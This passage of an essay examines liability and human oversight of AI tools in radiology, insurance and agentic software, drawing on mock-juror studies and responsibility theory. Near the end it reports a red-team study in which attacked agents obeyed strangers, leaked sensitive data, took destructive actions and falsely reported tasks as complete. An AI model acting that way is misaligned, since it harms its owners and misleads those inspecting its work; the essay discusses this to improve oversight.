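| The AI flagged a bleed, and jurors learned that half of its flags are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed each time, but disagreeing with the AI raised the share by nearly 23 points compared with agreeing with it. This isn't necessarily irrational, because a radiologist who overlooks a bleed after a warning may have been more careless than one who had no warning. But many jurors probably overestimated the AI's accuracy, since the penalty disappeared when they learned that half of the flags were false (last row). Bernstein thinks people often treat AI as "magic".

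This creates pressure to order more tests. Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans and is right about 50 of them. A careful radiologist correctly dismisses 40 of the false alarms but also dismisses one real bleed. If that patient sues for $1 million and the radiologist has a 73 per cent chance of losing, the expected cost is $730,000. The 40 patients who avoided further tests won't be part of the case. A colleague who orders more tests for all 100 patients avoids this risk.

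Ordering more tests may well be the right policy for brain bleeds, because missing a bleed is dangerous. The same pressure to follow up does more harm if the follow-up is a risky operation. This pressure also makes the reviewer less useful, since a radiologist who never dismisses a flag corrects none of the system's false alarms.

How a hospital organises the work can reduce the penalty. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which the same research group gave 282 mock jurors a case where the AI had correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist read it both before and after the flag.

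Reading the scan first also gives the radiologist an independent view of it, so the legally safer method is probably the medically better one. But it takes more time, and a hospital that mainly wants legal protection could ask for a first reading so brief that it adds nothing. The jurors knew how many readings there had been, but a hurried reading may look the same in the records as a careful one.

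In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pattern holds outside the United States. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers surveyed 248 German physicians as well as 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople. Everyone read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

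| Dose given and AI advice | American laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, AI agreed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, AI disagreed | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' third rating as 60.07, which must be a slip for 6.07.)

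Americans rated a doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose, whether it was standard or unusual, but only 0.29 points higher for giving the standard dose. Among German physicians, the AI's support raised ratings most when the dose was unusual, by 0.76 points. Among German laypeople, it made almost no difference in that situation. No group gave significantly higher ratings to a doctor who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave the standard dose than to one who followed the AI. That is surprising, because doctors have traditionally protected themselves by doing what other doctors do.

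Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. That may be good if the AI is right. But the study suggests that following the AI's advice can also protect a doctor from liability when a patient is harmed, which gives doctors less reason to look for mistakes.

The effects are modest. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so even the doctors who went against the AI seemed fairly reasonable. The study tested only one story, and the physicians came from university hospitals and may have had little experience as court experts. None of these experiments let jurors deliberate or hear opposing witnesses, and real malpractice cases usually settle before a jury sees them. But doctors decide based on what they fear might happen in court, and Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, said the cost of disagreeing with AI is already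 "too high".

Whether liability encourages people to follow an AI tool or overrule it depends on who can sue. A patient may sue an insurer's medical director for denying care but has no reason to sue her for approving it, so liability to patients would encourage her to overrule a tool that recommends too many denials. Federal law displaced most of the patients' claims against UnitedHealth, while the company's staff targets rewarded agreement with the tool.

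### Does the cost fall on those with control?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the hospital example, the nurse could have checked the chart, the hospital could have given her fewer patients, and the developer could have tested the system on more cases, but no single rule gives all three the right incentive.

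Proportionate liability comes closest in theory because each party pays for its own failings. In practice, it depends on jurors who tend to blame the nearest human, and it rewards a deployer for encouraging that tendency. If the nurse has no money, each percentage point of fault that the hospital's lawyers shift to her saves the hospital $1,000 and costs the patient the same amount. A moral crumple zone then protects the organisation's finances as well as its reputation.

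Vicarious liability removes that reward, because the hospital pays the nurse's share anyway. It also puts the cost on the party that decides how long she has for each patient. Suppose more time would cost the hospital $40 per case and prevent one $100,000 loss in every 1,000 cases, a saving of $100 per case. A hospital that pays half of each loss would save $50 per case and should provide the time, but if it paid only its own 30 per cent, it would save $30, and letting the errors happen would be cheaper.

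Strict liability is most suitable for the developer, which knows the most about the system's errors and can spread the cost over all its customers. But a developer has little control over a hospital that ignores its warnings. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it may raise its prices or stop selling a system that prevents more harm than it causes. The European approach partly addresses this by letting the manufacturer pay the victim first and then seek reimbursement from the hospital. Joint and several liability works the same way for victims in general, but the party that pays first may have had little control over the harm.

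*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) makes the fullest case for moving liability away from reviewers. People outside the loop select the data and design, train and test the system. The person in the loop usually sees only the output and may not know how the system can go wrong. Tschider argues that companies nevertheless use reviewers to protect themselves from liability, since a defendant in a product case can blame human error, and every added human decision point provides another person to blame. Contracts that limit a developer's liability protect it further. As a result, Tschider writes, otherwise unsafe systems have come to depend on humans for their safety.

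Tschider proposes a law that would shift liability to those outside the loop and set standards for how they design, test and govern AI. This fits the findings of experiments on human checks. If even experienced radiologists correct fewer than half of an AI's wrong suggestions, it makes little sense to give them most of the liability. The law would also reduce the pressure to agree with the AI, because radiologists who did not expect to be held liable for a mistaken disagreement could say what the scan seemed to show.

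One objection to shielding professionals from liability is that they might take less care. A medical director who could never be liable for a denial would have one less reason to read the file, and patients reasonably expect their doctors to answer for carelessness. Liability also creates a record, because American insurers must report a malpractice payment on behalf of a named doctor to a national database. Hospitals consult this database before they let a doctor practise. If a patient sues only the hospital and the hospital pays, the doctor is not reported, and the next employer may never find out about the case.

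This objection is weaker than it seems, because insurance already pays most of what doctors owe, so the threat of paying damages is often not what makes them careful. Licensing boards and employers can still discipline a doctor who skims files, and an employer that pays for every mistake has a strong reason to do so. But an employer can also punish staff who disagree with the AI. Liability also encourages care only if reviewers expect courts to recognise that care. If real jurors judge as mock jurors do, a radiologist who disagrees with an AI after careful thought may be in more legal danger than one who follows it without thinking.

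The law could reasonably make the deployer and the developer compensate the patient, and hold reviewers personally liable only when they ignore clear evidence. The nurse in the example might then owe nothing for an error she had no time to find. Walter's medical director would find it harder to avoid liability, because the evidence was in her notes.

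## How can the role be designed so that responsibility is deserved?

Holding reviewers liable for ignoring clear evidence is fair only if they had time to find that evidence and the power to act on it. The deployer largely controls both, so a deployer that wants its reviewers to answer for their decisions has to give them a job that a careful person could do well.

### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, where the usual response to fears was to keep a person in or on the loop. But that person may not be effective, as Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, particularly if the system works far faster than people can. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what else was needed. They built on Fischer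 and Ravizza's account of responsibility to propose two conditions, which they called *tracking* and *tracing*.

A system passes the test for tracking if it would behave differently were the relevant human reasons different. Suppose an insurer's process stops paying on day 17 for a patient who can dress and climb stairs. If it would also stop on day 17 for an otherwise identical patient who can do neither, it does not track medical need. The test applies to staff and software together, so the process can pass even if the software takes no account of whether a patient can climb stairs, provided that a nurse's note about this reliably changes the result.

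*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends more on whether the system's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons than on a causal link between operator and machine, which is how engineers usually think of control. A physician who signs every denial is a cause of each one, but she has little control in this sense if what she thinks about a patient has no effect on which denials go out.

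It matters whose reasons a system tracks. If stays get shorter whenever managers tighten a target, the process tracks the managers' reasons perfectly. But as Baum and colleagues explain, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued that a system should track the reasons that actually count for or against an action, regardless of what motivates the person in charge. This standard rules out a target that ignores patients' needs, but it doesn't settle how much weight an insurer may give to cost, which reasonable people disagree about.

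The tracing condition requires that a system's actions be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or uses it (quoted from the original article in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians). That person could be an engineer, so a system could be under meaningful human control even if its reviewer understands almost nothing about it. The reviewer deserves responsibility for a decision only if she is one of the people who understand the system.

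An invented insurer shows how the same job can fail or pass:

| | Role that fails | Redesigned role |
|---|---|---|
| What the physician sees first | The estimated stay and a completed denial form | The patient's notes, and then the estimate |
| Time for each file | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |
| What she knows about the tool | Its name | Which patients it gets wrong, and how her own past decisions turned out |
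| What happens if she refuses | She must explain herself, and the refusal counts against her target | The refusal stands unless another physician reads the file and overturns it in writing |
| Tracking | A note about severe pain rarely changes the outcome | The same note usually changes it |
| Tracing | Nobody who understands the tool's limits has a say in its use | She can answer for the medical judgement, and a named executive for the tool and the caseload |

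In the redesigned role, a physician who signs a denial without reading the notes deserves blame for it, because a careful colleague in her place would probably have stopped the denial. She isn't to blame for an error that the notes could not have revealed.

Designing the role better makes blame fairer but may not change who is blamed. In the hospital triage experiment, the quality of control had no detectable effect on how responsible people thought the nurse was. To assign blame fairly, an investigator or a court would have to look at how the job worked before judging the person who did it.

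### Changing the reviewer's job

Asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the AI's output seems to make them more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Radiologists who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. In terms of the earlier error formula, judging first may raise both the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs overridden. It is therefore most useful where the system is often wrong or a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

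Giving each reviewer fewer cases costs money, unless some cases go without review. Suppose reviewers who spend 8 minutes on every file catch 20 of every 100 errors. With the same staff, the insurer could have a third of the files read for 24 minutes each. If it chose those files at random and reviewers caught 60 per cent of the errors in them, they would still catch only 20, because two-thirds of the errors would be in files that nobody read. If software could pick a third of the files, containing 80 of the 100 errors, the reviewers would catch 48. So extra time helps most when the insurer can tell which files need it. The Swedish breast-screening trial worked roughly this way, with the AI's score deciding how many radiologists read each scan. This approach suits an insurer's approvals better than its denials, because a patient who loses care has a stronger claim to human review.

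The main argument for protecting refusals is that, without protection, reviewers may feel they have to justify rejecting an AI system's output. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports interviews that Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee conducted with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. One participant said that where an AI system's output had become the default, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". But a reviewer who can refuse anything without consequences may refuse too much, as some judges do when they overrule recommendations to release defendants. A better rule would protect any decision that the evidence in the file supported at the time, whether the reviewer accepted the output or refused it.

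Requiring a written reason only for refusals creates a similar problem, because it makes agreeing less work. The deployer could ask for a sentence in both cases that names the facts in the file supporting the decision. A reviewer cannot easily write that sentence about a file she hasn't opened, although she can learn to paste in stock phrases. Records can also include information the system leaves out. The workers in the interview study wanted a way to register exceptions, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency.

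A reviewer's override rate is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they review, although a reviewer who never overrides the system may be approving everything unread. Suppose ten of 100 outputs are wrong and two reviewers each override ten. The first overrides exactly the wrong ones, leaving no errors. The second picks ten at random, which on average corrects one error and spoils nine good outputs, leaving 18 errors.

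To tell them apart, the deployer has to know which outputs were wrong. It can have experts re-examine a sample of past decisions, or plant known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Either method needs a fair number of cases. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors on average could easily catch between 8 and 16 out of 20 planted ones, so a manager shouldn't judge her on a single month. Planted errors must also never reach a patient, whatever the reviewer does with them.

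All these measures leave the deployer to decide whether its own check works. Under what Green calls *institutional oversight*, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. If it could not, it would have to change the arrangement or do without the algorithm. The public would then be able to review the plan, which would need democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, who can compare alternatives and set the caseload.

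Approval in advance has weaknesses too. An agency could run its trial with its best staff and plenty of time, then give the job to hurried beginners. Test results also go out of date when the developer updates the model or the caseload grows, so approval should lapse after a major change. A private insurer has no equivalent democratic process, though a regulator could demand the same evidence from it.

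Someone also has to monitor the system once it is in use. Gaube and colleagues divide this work into *real-time* oversight of single outputs, *systemic* oversight of results across many cases, and *compliance* oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. An analyst with a year of results might notice that a tool shortens hospital stays more for one group of patients than for another. The physician is not to blame for missing such a pattern, but the deployer can be at fault if it never assigned anyone to look for it.

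Some employers may keep a reviewer mainly to improve speed or accuracy and give her little control over the results. Faas and colleagues say the employer should then tell her clearly where her responsibility ends, so she does not become a scapegoat. This is a reasonable second best, as long as the employer tells the people affected by the decisions the same thing.

### Approving what an agent does

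AI agents make all of this harder because they may take hundreds of actions in the time a person needs to check a few. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how this affects human approval in software teams whose agents write code. Once agents generate decisions much faster than people can verify them, approval continues as a formality, and people increasingly base it on indirect signals instead of understanding.

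Suppose AI agents submit 240 changes to a program each day, and one engineer has eight hours to review them, which gives her two minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can do only 24. For the other 216, she may just look at whether the automated tests passed. She can refuse any change, but she has time to judge only a tenth of them. Romanchuk and Bondar stress that this shortfall doesn't come from laziness or poor practice. Their paper is an argument about how such teams work and does not measure how often people approve bad changes.

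Older evidence on permission requests supports the same conclusion. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied people installing apps that asked for access to parts of their phones. Only 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions, and 3 per cent of those who took an online survey could answer three questions about what they meant. An app asks for these permissions once, whereas an agent may ask many times an hour.

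People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent but also interrupted it more often. Experienced users may have moved from being in the loop (approving each action) to being on the loop (monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed). That could be sensible if they knew when to step in, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

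### Setting the rules in advance

Baum and colleagues propose moving most of the human work to before and after the agent acts. They draw on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated machinery, in which a person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, and monitoring an agent constantly would defeat the purpose of having one. So the person in charge should concentrate on planning, instructing and learning.

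A manager who delegates to an employee does something similar, but an employee brings years of training and can ask what the manager meant. Baum and colleagues think that people need to spell out much more for an agent, in what they call a *normative agenda*. It states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must refer a decision to a person. The agenda doesn't have to be complete, because the person in charge revises it after inspecting what the agent did.

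The research-group leader's correspondence agent, for example, handles dozens of messages an hour. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away far more students than collaborators or journalists. The group leader considers supervising students one of her main duties and would reject this pattern if she saw it. She can't see it in any single refusal, so she could have approved every one and still failed her students.

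Suppose the agent handles 1,200 messages in a week. Reading them all at a minute each would take 20 hours. A count of declined requests could expose the problem with the students in a few minutes if the agent had declined 24 of their 40 requests but only 12 of the 60 from everyone else. Rare errors need a different kind of inspection. If the agent wrongly forwarded three confidential manuscripts that week, a random sample of 60 messages would have only about a 14 per cent chance of including any of them. But if it sent just 30 messages with attachments, she could check them all in half an hour.

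By then, though, other people would have the manuscripts. The agenda should therefore make the agent ask her before it does anything she can't undo. Thirty attachments a week means about six requests a working day, which she can consider properly. Approving a few important actions seems much better than approving everything, and Baum and colleagues intend their proposal to work alongside such checks.

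They distinguish four ways in which the arrangement can fail:

| Failure | What might happen with the correspondence agent | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group leader never says that students have priority | The group leader |
| Translation | She does say so, but the software reduces it to a rule about answering students quickly, so they get prompt refusals | The developer |
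| Compliance | The software holds her ban on sharing manuscripts correctly, but the agent sends one to a stranger who asks persuasively | The developer |
| Inspection | The records show the refusals for weeks, but she never looks | The group leader, or the developer if nobody could have made sense of the records |

This is more useful than asking whether "the human" or "the AI" was at fault, because each failure may need a different repair. More than one party may have to answer, as Baum and colleagues accept, following Zimmerman. For example, a developer may have to explain why the agent obeyed a stranger, while the group leader explains why it had access to unpublished manuscripts.

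Compliance failures are well documented. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler, Yen and colleagues (2026) attacked working agents to see how they would fail. As Baum and colleagues summarise the results, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on computer systems and reported tasks as complete when they were not. False reports are especially troublesome because they can also mislead whoever inspects the agent's work. The group leader would therefore need records that the agent did not write, such as the mail server's list of messages sent.

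Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put off using a high-risk agent if they cannot give it instructions that preserve their reasons, inspect its behaviour and correct it reliably. They think current systems probably don't meet this standard. It seems right that an organisation shouldn't pretend to oversee an agent it can't oversee. But whether to wait also depends on how well people do the same work without the agent, because waiting harms somebody too if they are doing it badly.

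### Luck and the appearance of control

Suppose two group leaders write the same sensible agenda for their AI agents and inspect the results equally well. One agent receives a strange combination of messages that leads it to reveal a confidential draft, while the other never does. The leaders differ only in their luck, but only the first has a harm to answer for.

Baum and colleagues reply that their proposal makes leaders depend less on luck in how the agent behaves and more on luck in whether the agenda covers the cases that arise. They hold leaders to strict moral answerability, so an unlucky leader owes an explanation, but she can avoid blame by showing that she could not reasonably have anticipated the problem.

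This answer is fair in principle, but in practice a missing rule looks obvious once somebody has been hurt by its absence. One safeguard is to keep dated versions of the agenda and apply Reason's substitution test to each, by asking what other careful people in her position had written by the same date.

A more serious objection is that the role may create only an illusion of control. A company could produce a long agenda and a file of signed inspection reports without affecting what its agent does. Baum and colleagues concede that nothing in their proposal prevents this, though they think it makes the pretence easier to detect. The company could apply the tracking condition by giving the agent 200 test messages, changing one instruction, and giving it the same messages again. If the new instruction should have altered 30 replies but altered only two, the written agenda is not controlling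 the agent. The company could also test its inspections by checking whether an inspector's findings have ever led to a change in the agenda.

The proposal also works best for someone who chose the agent and can write her own rules. Many people will look after an agent that their employer chose. SmarterArticles describes guidance from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group that organisations should name a human accountable for every decision, but also govern the whole system, including its developers and the company using it. Naming an employee is much easier than governing a system, so companies may do only the first. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's policies can limit what a person can put in the agenda. An employee who cannot change the rules, limit the agent's access or switch it off should not have to answer for those things.

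### The responsibility cascade

SmarterArticles also describes the *responsibility cascade*, a framework published in the journal *Digital Society*, in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's work. One model might draft a plan, another look up data, and a third program make a payment. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* warns that later agents may treat an earlier mistake as fact and take an irreversible action based on it before any person has reviewed the whole chain.

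Baum and colleagues leave out cases in which several agents work together or several people share the oversight. This is a problem because each person could write a good agenda for one agent and inspect it properly, and the combination could still do harm. Suppose a process has five steps, each right 98 per cent of the time, and any error spoils the result. If errors at different steps are unrelated, nearly 10 per cent of results will be wrong, although everyone in charge of a step can truthfully say that it almost always works.

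On Zimmerman's view, dividing a task into more steps does not reduce each person's responsibility. Each person does lose knowledge of the whole and the power to change it, which can excuse someone in charge of one step. It doesn't excuse whoever joined the five steps together, because that person could have worked out the combined error rate before anything went wrong.

Better records would help establish who did what. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined make users responsible for an agent's output no matter how independently the agent acted. It suggests recording separately who started an action, approved the plan, carried out the change and released it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes calculating each party's share of responsibility from a record of the agent's steps. In its example of an agent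 navigating websites, the user's share is negligible unless the user had authorised the action or been told of the risk.

Such records could protect users from being blamed by default. But a record of causes doesn't establish how much each kind of contribution should count, and the calculation needs those weights to produce exact shares. A record also can't give anyone authority they lacked at the time.

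The most promising remedy is to apply Green's approach to the whole chain. Before the agents start work, one organisation would have to show how often the whole process fails, which actions need a person's approval, and who can stop it. Solicitors Journal similarly argues that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review. The employee who approves a payment at the last step would then be responsible for what she could check, and the organisation would be responsible for having connected the steps that led to it.
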